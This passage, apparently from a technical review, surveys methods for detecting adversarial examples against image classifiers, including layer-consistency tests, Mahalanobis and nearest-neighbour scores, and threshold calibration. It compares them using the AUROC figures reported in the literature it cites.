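These averages include perturbation budgets up to 64/255, where the change is easy to see. On the VGG network, PASA's AUROC against FGSM was 0.95 at 64/255 but only 0.63 at 8/255.

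### One layer predicted from another

A detector can also check whether features from different layers of the network are consistent with each other, without altering the image. On clean images, particular early features occur with particular late ones, because the network computes the late features from the early ones and processes similar combinations repeatedly. An attack can break this pattern, as it did in the VGG-16 measurements of Asadi and colleagues, where the features drifted towards a wrong class only in the deeper layers.

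Yun and colleagues' Recovery Testing (RT) works backwards from the penultimate features z_L:

1. For each of n earlier stages k, train a small network R_k on clean images to rebuild the features z_k(x) from z_L(x).
2. For a new input, compute the error e_k = ‖z_k(x) − R_k(z_L(x))‖₂² at each stage.
3. Convert the errors into shares q_k that add up to 1, with q_k proportional to exp(e_k), and compute their entropy H(q). The entropy is log n when all the errors are equal and close to 0 when one of them dominates.
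4. Compute RT(x) = (log n − H(q)) × log(average of the e_k).

If three stages have errors of 1, 1 and 1, the first factor and the score are both zero. With errors of 1, 1 and 4, the first factor is 0.73, the second is log 2 = 0.69, and the score is 0.51. The score is therefore high when errors are both large and concentrated in a few stages, which fits Yun and colleagues' hypothesis that attacks cause a few large jumps. When the average error is below 1, however, the second factor is negative, and concentration lowers the score.

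Detection depends mostly on how large the errors are and little on how concentrated they are. Yun and colleagues removed each factor in turn on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 and averaged the AUROC over five attacks. The average fell from 0.96 to 0.95 without the concentration factor and to 0.86 without the error-size factor.

Yun and colleagues also prove that, if the rebuilding error at a stage is at most r on the clean image, it is certain to rise when an attack moves the real features at that stage by more than 2r plus the distance it moves the rebuilt ones. If the penultimate layer has lost most of the detail in an early stage, r is large and hides the effect of small attacks. The error also need not rise if an attack moves the early and late features together, so that they still match as they would in a natural image.

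RT can't check the last step, from penultimate features to logits, because no later layer exists from which to rebuild the logits. For this Yun and colleagues use Logit-layer Testing (LT), which goes back to altered copies of the image. It learns between one and six mild transformations W_g from clean images, and computes

LT(x) = average over g of [log(H(p(x)) × Δp_g + c) − log(Δz_g + c)].

H(p(x)) is the entropy of the class probabilities. Δp_g is the squared distance between the probabilities for W_g x and a vector with 1 for the class originally predicted and 0 elsewhere. It is at least ½ if the transformation changes the predicted class. Δz_g is the average squared change in the features, and c is a tiny constant. The score is high when a transformation changes the prediction a lot but the features only a little.

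Much of LT's success depends on the entropy, which the detector can compute from the original input alone. When Yun and colleagues removed the entropy, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.59 against PGD and from nearly 1 to 0.57 against AutoAttack.

The combined score, RLT, puts both tests on a common scale by converting each score's percentile among clean images to the matching standard normal value. It is the sum of the squares of these two values. An input at the 97.7th percentile on one test and the 50th on the other gets 2² + 0² = 4, while a clean input gets 2 on average. A score at the 2.3rd percentile also contributes 4, because squaring removes the sign. RLT can therefore be used without knowing in advance whether an attack raises or lowers a score, but clean images with unusually low or high scores can cause false alarms.

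*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) introduces Layer Regression, which joins slices from several early layers into one vector v(x). A small network m, trained on clean images, uses v(x) to predict the penultimate vector h(x). The score is the squared prediction error, ‖m(v(x)) − h(x)‖₂², and the threshold is a chosen percentile of the scores of clean images.

This approach relies on an attack barely moving the early features, so that m still predicts roughly the penultimate vector of the original image. The detector doesn't have the original, and this prediction is about as close as it can get to recovering that vector. Choosing which layers to predict from involves a trade-off, because h is easier to predict from layers closer to it, but the attack disturbs those layers more. For a ResNet-50, Mumcu and Yilmaz used the 5th, 8th and 13th convolutional layers.

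In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 with six networks and seven attacks, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.976, compared with 0.829 for the best of seven other defences. Its AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 on the ImageNet ResNet-50. In the same tests, feature squeezing had an AUROC of 0.93 on one combination of network and attack and below 0.01 on another, so its direction problem is not limited to one experiment.

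The test was somewhat favourable to Layer Regression. Mumcu and Yilmaz assume that the attacker maximises the classifier's loss. All seven attacks do this, and none searches for the smallest change that works. An image close to a decision boundary needs only a small movement of h, which could easily be less than the regression's ordinary error. They also kept only clean images that the network classified correctly, which removes many of the ambiguous images most likely to cause false alarms.

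The idea of checking layers against clean data is older than both methods. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that adversarial examples leave the range of normal features at different layers. Its detector needs only one pass through the classifier, unlike methods that rerun the classifier on many altered copies of the input.

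### A second opinion from an outside network

BEYOND, which He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, introduced, uses altered copies again but passes them through a different network. The outside network learned from images without labels, by a method called SimSiam that trains it to give an image and its altered versions similar features. He and colleagues then added a layer that turns those features into class labels. The detector proceeds as follows:

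1. Make 50 altered copies of the input, for example by changing the colours or rotating it.
2. Count how many copies the outside network puts in the class that the protected classifier gave the input.
3. Count how many copies have outside-network features close to those of the input, measured by cosine similarity.
4. Flag the input if either count is below its threshold. Clean images set both thresholds, for a false positive rate of 5%.

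If the classifier labels an attacked cat a dog and the outside network labels 46 of the 50 copies cats, the label count is at most 4 and the input looks suspicious. The label count depends on whether the altered copies return to the right class, not on how far the attack moved the features. It should therefore help with the small perturbations that defeat distance scores, and He and colleagues did find that it worked better than the feature count when the perturbation was small and worse when it was large.

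They also derive a condition for the label count to work. The outside classifier's gain (how much its output changes per unit of change in the image) must be at most √2/(2ε) on the altered copies, where ε is the Euclidean budget. The limit is 1.41 for ε = 0.5 and 0.71 for ε = 1. This assumes that the outside classifier labels the copies correctly when there is no attack and that a linear approximation holds.

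The first assumption holds less well on harder datasets. The outside network was 90.7% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, almost as accurate as the ResNet-18 it protected. On ImageNet it was 68.3% accurate against the classifier's 80.9%. More disagreement on clean images forces the label threshold down, so some attacks go undetected. BEYOND also needs an outside network suited to the kind of image being classified, and one may not exist for medical scans, for example.

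At a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, BEYOND caught the following shares of attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86% | 61% |
| PGD | 83% | 90% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91% | 77% |
| AutoAttack | 93% | 84% |

### Results and costs when the attacker ignores the detector

Yun and colleagues compared their tests with BEYOND on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 and an ImageNet DenseNet-121. The budget was 0.05 (about 13/255) for FGSM, 0.02 (about 5/255) for PGD and 8/255 for the other attacks. The table gives AUROCs rounded to two places.

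| Detector | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-10: Square | ImageNet: FGSM | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LT | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| RLT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| BEYOND | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

On CIFAR-10, RT scored 0.97 against PGD, while LT and BEYOND both scored 0.99. BEYOND is the most consistent of the four, and RLT matches or beats it against gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD. Combining RT and LT does not always help. The combined score was worse than either test alone against the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet, and slightly worse than LT against Square Attack.

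The near-perfect figures need some caution. Yun and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9999 for RLT against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In a separate test with the same type of network and the same budget, RLT caught 88.9% of AutoAttack images at a false positive rate of 5% and 93.9% at 50%. The 6.1% it missed at the 50% rate scored below at least half of the clean images, so the AUROC can't be above 0.97. The two results therefore can't describe the same set of attacked images and the same trained detector. The lower one is the safer guide for choosing a threshold.

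BEYOND is accurate but needs a lot of memory. It adds 20.6 million parameters to the ResNet-110's 1.7 million, or 11.9 times as many, while RLT adds 2.6 million, or 1.5 times as many. In a test on CIFAR-100 with PGD, recovery networks with 0.24 times the classifier's parameters reached an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.998 for the largest version.

These ratios depend on the classifier, because the outside network has a fixed size. Yun and colleagues calculate that a standard 38-million-parameter SimSiam network is 47 times as large as a small MobileNet but only 4.8 times as large as a RepVGG, so the overhead matters much less for large classifiers. Parameter counts also don't measure running time. BEYOND processes the input and 50 copies, while RT needs a single pass through the classifier and its small recovery networks.

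Recovery networks need some redesign for each architecture. To adapt RLT to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, Yun and colleagues trained 80 recovery networks on its 12 blocks and its input layer. Together, the recovery networks have about a third as many parameters as the transformer. At a budget of 0.03, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.95 for FGSM, 0.91 for PGD and nearly 1 for Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.88, 0.85 and nearly 1. These results are good, but those for FGSM and PGD are lower than on the convolutional networks.

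A detector can do without a stand-in if its designers know which attack to expect. Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, attached four small classifiers to different stages of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and trained them on clean and attacked images. The system flags an input if at least two of the four classify it as adversarial. It detected 97.5% of FGSM images, 94.2% of DeepFool images and about 85% of PGD and Carlini–Wagner images, and flagged at most 0.06% of clean ones. The classifier attached to the last group of blocks was the most accurate of the four against every attack.

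That false positive rate is far below the 5% that most stand-in detectors use. But Sivamani and colleagues trained the detectors on the same attack they tested them on, with a budget of 0.2 for FGSM and PGD, and left unseen attacks to future work. RT, LT, Layer Regression and BEYOND learn from clean images alone, so their designers don't have to guess the attack in advance.

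## Detectors that compare an input with stored examples

A detector can also compare an input with the network's training images. The designer runs these images through the network once and stores their features or a summary of them. The detector then measures how well a new input's features fit that record. The record describes clean images in general rather than the particular image the attacker started from, so there is little for the detector to find when an attack moves the feature vector h from one position typical of clean images to another.

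### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that the images of each class occupy a thin region of feature space. They expect an attack to push an image out of its own class's region and towards the wrong one, without quite entering it. Their detector estimates how crowded the space around the input is:

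1. Run the training images through the network and store their last-hidden-layer features φ(x_i), sorted by class.
2. Run the new input x through the network and note the predicted class t.
3. Compute K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²), summed over the stored images of class t.
4. Flag x if K(x) is low.

The bandwidth σ sets how far each stored image's influence reaches. With σ = 2, stored images at distances 1, 2 and 6 contribute 0.78, 0.37 and 0.0001, so the two nearest supply almost all of the score. If σ is too small, even clean inputs score close to zero when they fall in the gaps between stored images. If it is too large, the estimate smooths away the shape of the region. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the value that makes the training data most likely.

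The density score fails when the attacked features land close to the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues add a second score for that case. They run the input through the network 50 times, switching off a random half of the units in certain layers each time, and measure how much the outputs vary. Large variation means the network is uncertain. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images combines the two scores.

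On CIFAR-10, the two scores responded very differently to an attack that stops at the class boundary and one that continues past it. The middle columns show how often an attacked image's score moved in the expected direction from the original image's score.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Density fell | Uncertainty rose | AUROC, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70% | 75% | 0.72 |
| Repeated FGSM, stopped at the boundary | 76% | 83% | 0.81 |
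| Repeated FGSM, continued well past it | 99% | 4% | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner, changing few pixels | 92% | 93% | 0.92 |

An attack that pushes an input well past the decision boundary makes the network more certain about it than about the original. The uncertainty score then rates the adversarial input as less suspicious than the original, so detection has to rely on the density score.

Unlike many later tests, this one included images with random changes of about the same size as the attacks in its clean group, so the detector could not succeed by flagging every disturbance. But the perturbations were large. The FGSM changes had an average Euclidean length of 2.74, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10. FGSM was still the hardest of these attacks to detect.

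### Distance to the class means

Kernel density gives every direction in feature space the same weight. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, weight each direction by how much clean images vary along it. They model the features of each class c as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The detector score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

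D(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

This is the total deviation used earlier for a single cloud, except that each class now has its own centre. The detector uses the nearest class, even if the network predicted a different one.

The case for the Gaussian model comes from the network's last layer. If every class is equally common, the most likely class for h is the one with the smallest distance. Multiplying out the distance and halving it gives

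½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c.

The term ½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h is the same for every class, so it drops out of the comparison. The remaining terms have the form of the logit w_c · h + b_c with the sign reversed, where w_c = Σ⁻¹ μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore give the same kind of classifier that the network already uses. Lee and colleagues found that picking the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network itself.

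Features that are not Gaussian can also suit a linear last layer, so the converse does not hold. But the algebra does show that the distance adds a term missing from the logits. This term drops out of the classification but stays in the detector score, and it grows when h moves far in any direction, including directions that don't affect the predicted class.

The full method has some further steps:

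1. At the end of each block of layers, average each feature map, and compute the class means and Σ from the training images.
2. For a new image, find the nearest class mean at that layer.
3. Change every pixel value by a tiny amount, in whichever direction brings the features closer to that mean, and compute the distance again. Lee and colleagues found that this can widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs.
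4. Add up the distances from all the layers, using weights that a logistic regression learns from clean and attacked images.

### One point, two distances

Suppose a network has only two features in its penultimate layer. For clean images of class a, these features average (10, 4), have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, and vary independently. After an attack, an image has features (10, 6).

- The Euclidean distance to the mean is √(0² + 2²) = 2. About half of all clean images of the class are further away than that, so the point looks ordinary.
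- The Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by its standard deviation first, which gives √((0/3)² + (2/0.5)²) = 4. Only about one clean image in 3,000 is further away, so the point looks very unusual.

A clean image at (14.5, 4) has a Euclidean distance of 4.5, more than twice that of the attacked image, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.5, which a third of clean images exceed. No threshold on Euclidean distance can flag the attacked image without also flagging the clean one.

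Mahalanobis distance can miss attacks that move features in the direction in which clean features vary most. An attack that ends at (16, 4) has moved three times as far as one that ends at (10, 6), but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2, and about one in seven clean images has a larger distance.

The Mahalanobis distance also has the practical advantage of staying the same when a feature and its weights are rescaled without changing the network's outputs, because Σ changes to match. The same rescaling would change the kernel density score and Euclidean nearest neighbours.

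### The directions that do the work

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) doubted the Mahalanobis detector's assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. A network's last layer compares classes largely by the angle of the feature vector h, so each class's features should spread outwards from the origin in a different direction, and one matrix can't fit them all. They therefore looked for another reason why the detector works.

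The 512 penultimate features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet can be split into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much clean images vary along them. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over these directions of the input's squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance in that direction. A simple classifier that used only the nine directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, as good as one that used all 512. One that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

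Detection showed the reverse pattern. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's classes. The 503 weak directions alone reached an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the full distance. The nine strong directions alone reached 0.88, and plain Euclidean distance reached 0.89.

House numbers are foreign images, so they don't show how well a detector catches attacks. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a simpler version of the full method on attacks, using a single cloud and no class labels. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC matched the original's, at 0.91 against DeepFool and 0.96 against Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC against DeepFool was 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the original, so the class means carry some information when there are many classes.

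If this account is right, the detector mostly picks up movement that the attack doesn't need. Ordinary attacks disturb the weak directions anyway, but an attacker doesn't have to.

A detector that relies on weak directions also needs a careful estimate of Σ, because a few odd training images can inflate the variance in a weak direction and hide a real signal there. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates Σ with the minimum covariance determinant, which uses only the subset of training images, of a given size, whose features fill the smallest volume. Keeping just over half of the images gives the most protection against outliers, while keeping three quarters makes better use of the data.

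Zhang and colleagues also let each class have its own covariance matrix. This requires estimating more numbers from fewer images, so they first compress the features with a random projection. The projection mixes weak directions with strong ones, and it could lose part of the signal if most of the signal is in the weak directions.

### Nearest neighbours and local dimension

The simplest neighbour-based score is the distance from the input's features to the k-th closest stored vector. It makes no assumptions about how the features are distributed, but it requires keeping all the stored vectors. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images with 512 features each come to 25.6 million numbers, while ten class means and a shared covariance matrix come to about 136,000.

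Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, looks at the labels of the neighbours instead of their distances:

1. At each layer, find the k training images whose features are closest to those of the input.
2. For each class, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
3. Compute the share of held-out clean images that have at least as many disagreeing neighbours for their own correct class.
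4. Predict the class with the highest share, and treat that share as the credibility of the prediction. A low credibility is a reason to flag the input.

With four layers and k = 5, an input has 20 neighbours. An attacked cat image has five cat neighbours at the first layer, three cats and two dogs at the second, and only dogs at the last two. Eight of the 20 neighbours disagree with "dog" and twelve disagree with "cat", so the method predicts "dog". If only 2% of clean images have eight or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 0.02 and the input looks suspicious. The method depends on the input's early-layer features still resembling its true class, so an attacked image whose neighbours were dogs at every layer would get a high credibility.

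Ma, Li and colleagues, also in 2018, used the spacing of the neighbours. Their score is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many directions the data spread out in around a point. Let r_1 ≤ r_2 ≤ … ≤ r_k be the distances to the k nearest clean examples. Then

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹.

The formula is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2^m in m dimensions. In many dimensions, most neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the furthest one. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5.

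The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector is based on the hypothesis that an attack pushes an image off the thin region that clean images occupy, so that its neighbours surround it in more directions and its LID rises. The detector computes the LID at every layer and trains a logistic regression on the results. Of these methods, it takes the most work to set up because, as Yun and colleagues note, it needs both attacked training images and a neighbour search.

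### The scores of 2018

Lee and colleagues compared the three approaches on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They set aside a tenth of the test images to train each detector's logistic regression. They trained each detector once on the same attack used to test it and once only on FGSM. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Trained on | Repeated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
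| Kernel density with classifier confidence | same attack | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| LID | same attack | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis | same attack | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Kernel density with classifier confidence | FGSM | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| LID | FGSM | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Mahalanobis distance scored highest in every column. Its scores also dropped little when FGSM was the only attack used in training, except against DeepFool, where the score fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The drops may be small partly because the means and covariances come from clean images, and the attacked images mainly set one weight per layer.

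Kernel density's result of 0.16 is far worse than guessing, which fits the pattern Feinman and colleagues found with their uncertainty score. A detector that has learned from FGSM to flag low-confidence predictions will miss an attack that produces very confident predictions.

These figures are outdated because they predate AutoAttack and come from tests in which the attacker ignores the detector. They are still useful for comparing the three scores under the same conditions.

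### Classifiers trained on clean and attacked features

Another approach replaces the hand-made score with a classifier trained to tell clean features from attacked ones. Metzen and colleagues' small detector network learns to predict the probability that an image is adversarial from the feature maps of one layer of the frozen image classifier. It trains on every training image and an attacked copy of each. The feature maps also preserve changes that cancel out when the network averages them into the penultimate vector.

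On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that cut it below 10%. Guessing would score 50%, since half the images were clean and half were attacked. FGSM and the maximum-norm version of repeated FGSM changed each value by at most 4/255. The Euclidean version's largest budget comes to about 1.4/255 per value if spread evenly, and DeepFool had no fixed budget. These are respectable results for small changes, although each time the detector was tested on the same attack it had trained on.

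Detectors transferred unevenly to other attacks, and the results depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the maximum-norm version of an attack worked well on the Euclidean version, and vice versa. A detector trained on repeated FGSM also recognised plain FGSM, but one trained on plain FGSM did not recognise repeated FGSM well.

On ten ImageNet classes, transfer between the norms was much weaker. A detector trained on the Euclidean version of repeated FGSM was 90% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on the maximum-norm version, and between 63% and 78% accurate on the other three attacks. Metzen and colleagues think transfer depends on whether attacks choose consistently among the many possible perturbations. That seems right, and it means the designer can't know in advance how well a trained detector will work on other attacks.

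A more recent test of transfer uses attacks that target the detector as well as the classifier, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2018. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the true labels of attacked images. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. The detector score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer, so if the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9.

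The verifier trained only on PGD. The table shows how it did on CIFAR-10 against that attack and three others.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 39% |
| APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size | 0.79 | 39% |
| AutoAttack, followed by further PGD steps | 0.79 | 39% |
| Carlini–Wagner style, Euclidean | 0.65 | 3% |

The verifier did not perform worse against other maximum-norm attacks. Against the Euclidean attack, it caught less than 5% of adversarial images, while it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. That attack was also larger, with a Euclidean budget of 3.0, while a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs, the AUROC against the same attack was 0.88. If the network received those images at full size, a budget of 3.0 would be a smaller change per pixel, which may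 explain the difference.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used stored features during training. For each class, they recorded typical values of the activations (up to 256) that best separate real members of the class from adversarial images made to look like members. They used this record to build harder training attacks, whose internal activations resemble those of the target class.

The record of stored features improved the verifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but hurt detection. Removing it raised the AUROC against PGD from 0.79 to 0.83. Detection with stored features alone was much worse. A simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores how features vary together had an AUROC of 0.006 when the attack targeted it directly.

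### Moving a detector to another network

Stored means and neighbours work only for the network that produced them, because two equally accurate networks can arrange their features quite differently. An operator who replaces the classifier can rebuild them with one pass over the training images. Replacing a trained detector takes more work, because someone has to attack the new network and train a new detector on the results.

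Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to carry over part of the trained detector:

1. On the old classifier, average the feature maps at four stages and convert each set of averages into a vector of 128 numbers.
2. Train a small graph network, which compares the four vectors with each other and outputs the probability of an attack.
3. For the new classifier, freeze the graph network. Train only the conversion into 128 numbers and a small correction to each vector, which can change an entry by at most 0.1.
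4. Run every input through both classifiers, because the correction uses the old classifier's vectors for the same image.

The tests covered three changes of network on three datasets, with four attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector. The average AUROC was 0.88 with GraphRectify, 0.84 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network, and 0.30 for the original detector reused without adaptation.

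The attack is also designed to lower the detector's score, so a detector that is easy to fool will rate attacked images as cleaner than clean ones, giving an AUROC far below 0.5. The lowest AUROC, 0.14 for moving a detector from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, is not really a test of reuse, because the two networks have different numbers of features at each stage and the conversion layers had random weights. Direct reuse between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, whose feature counts match, still gave only 0.44 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

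The gain over training from scratch depends on how much data is available:

| Share of the new network's training data | From scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Reuse is worse when data are scarcest, which is a little surprising because that is when it would be most useful. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that a handful of images is too few to fit the conversion layers and corrections.

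The comparison may also overstate the benefit of reuse. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both detectors got at most 100 training steps on the new network, but the frozen part of GraphRectify had already trained for ten epochs on the old one. Training the from-scratch detector for longer might close some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because on SVHN, the house-number dataset, both detectors trained for 30 epochs and the gap was the widest, at 0.94 against 0.82. An operator also has to keep the old classifier running, which is a major drawback if the aim of replacing it was to cut costs.

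### Which layer to read

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) compares penultimate features with an alternative representation, the knowledge matrix. This matrix has one row per class and one column per pixel value, plus a column for the offsets. Each entry is the contribution of that pixel value, or of the offsets, to that class's logit, so each row sums to the logit.

Earlier work had proposed the knowledge matrix as the input for a detector. Armenta argues for using it because a network's hidden features can change even when what the network computes stays the same, while the knowledge matrix can't.

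Armenta ran 16 attacks on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each representation, Armenta fitted six standard detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and kernel density, to clean images and took the best of the six. The multi-layer method of Lee and colleagues was a separate baseline.

| What the detector reads | Average AUROC over 16 attacks |
|---|---|
| Knowledge matrix | 0.798 |
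| Penultimate features | 0.918 |
| Several layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.937 |

Detection worked better with the penultimate features than with the matrix on all 16 attacks. Armenta favours the matrix, which makes this result more believable, but had to take the numbers from finished tables because the files behind them no longer exist. Attacks evidently stand out more in the penultimate features, even though the matrix is more faithful to what the network computes.

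Using several layers gained only 0.019 over the penultimate layer alone. Even that may overstate the benefit. If Armenta followed the original recipe, the layer weights were fitted to attacked images, while the six standard detectors used only clean ones. But the single-layer figure also has an advantage, because it comes from the best of those six detectors, chosen after the results were known.

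Armenta also repeated the Mahalanobis test using only the strongest directions of each representation. With 16 directions, the penultimate features reached 0.925. This seems to conflict with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the weak directions contribute most to detection. Both results could hold, because Kamoi and Kobayashi removed the strong directions from a ResNet and looked for foreign images, whereas Armenta removed the weak ones from an AlexNet and looked for attacks. Weak directions may matter less for detecting attacks than for detecting foreign images.

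Earlier layers worked better in some other experiments. Lee and colleagues computed their score at different depths of a DenseNet and found that early features often separated DeepFool images from clean ones better than the final features. Metzen and colleagues found that a middle layer was best for most attacks. The penultimate layer is a reasonable choice for a detector that reads only one layer, but no experiment here shows that it is always the best.

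On the same dataset, CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues list deep k-nearest neighbours, which compares inputs with stored examples, at an AUROC of 0.51 against PGD and 0.52 against AutoAttack. This is about the same as random guessing and far below 0.918, but the tests differ in at least four ways.

Deep k-nearest neighbours scores an input by counting its neighbours' labels, while most of Armenta's detectors measure distance or density. An attack that moves an image deep into the wrong class gives it neighbours with that wrong label, even if its features are unusually far from all of them. In the early layers, neighbours may share colours or textures more than labels, so clean images could also have many neighbours with different labels. Asadi and colleagues' results for clean images in VGG-16 show that this would not be true of every network.

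Yun and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests use a ResNet-110, which has 64 penultimate features, compared with 4,096 in a standard AlexNet. With more features, an attack can disturb more directions unnecessarily, and a distance-based detector can pick up that disturbance.

An average over 16 attacks can hide failures on individual ones. PGD and AutoAttack may be harder to detect from neighbour labels than a typical attack on Armenta's list.

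**The choice of detector.** Armenta's figure is for the best of six detectors, while Yun and colleagues' is for one fixed method from 2018.

The score and the network seem the most likely causes of the gap, but separating their effects would require testing both detectors on the same network and the same attacked images. The number of layers does not explain the gap, because deep k-nearest neighbours uses every layer and still does far worse than a Mahalanobis detector that also uses every layer.

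## False alarms from ordinary noise and the rarity of attacks

Operators usually have many clean images and few real attacks, so the usual method sets a detector's threshold from clean images alone.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the operator is willing to flag a share α of clean images, for example 5%.

1. Finish building the detector, including any networks it trains.
2. Score n clean images that played no part in step 1.
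3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag a new input if its score is higher than that one.

With 99 clean images and α = 5%, k is 95. A new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five places are above the threshold, so the detector flags it with 5% probability. Ties can only lower this probability.

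The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so a detector that gave out random scores would also flag 5% of clean images, but it would catch only 5% of attacks. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the rule requires exchangeability, meaning that the new clean image must be as likely as any calibration image to land in any given place in the ranking of scores. Images from a new camera, or from the same camera at night, may not meet this condition.

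The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that operators with an "unlucky" set can have too many false alarms for as long as they use it. They offer a stricter rule that keeps the false alarm rate within its limit for at least a chosen share of operators, though it sometimes misses more anomalies. Yun and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a target false alarm rate of 5%. One calibration set in twenty gave a rate above 8.3% when the sets had 100 images, and above 5.8% when they had 2,500.

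Very low false-alarm targets need many more clean images. If n is too small, k is larger than n and the detector never flags anything, so a target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 clean images. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest clean score, and about one operator in seven would get a true false-alarm rate more than twice the target.

### When harmless images change

Yun and colleagues also tested how RLT, their combined detector, performs when new images differ from the calibration set. They set its threshold to flag 5% of one half of the CIFAR-10 test images, and it flagged 5.6% of the other half. They then altered the images in harmless ways and measured the false positive rate with both the old threshold and a new one set from images altered in the same way.

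| Change to the images | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

The operator can recalibrate the detector to stop flagging noisy images, but this means raising the threshold, so the detector then misses any attack that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

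A related analysis by Yun and colleagues, which compares each image with its original, shows the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. A threshold set from cropped images caught 96% of attacks but flagged 27% of flipped images and 22% of noisy ones. A threshold set from crops, flips and noise together flagged about 5% of each and caught 88% of attacks. The operator also has to know in advance which changes to include, since a threshold set only from noisy images flagged 66% of crops.

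In the random-noise test described earlier, the false-alarm rate at the 5% threshold rose to 17.5%, but only for noise of 32/255. The same noise caused a proportionally larger increase at a stricter threshold. When Yun and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of clean images, the rate rose to 12.4%, about twelve times the target.

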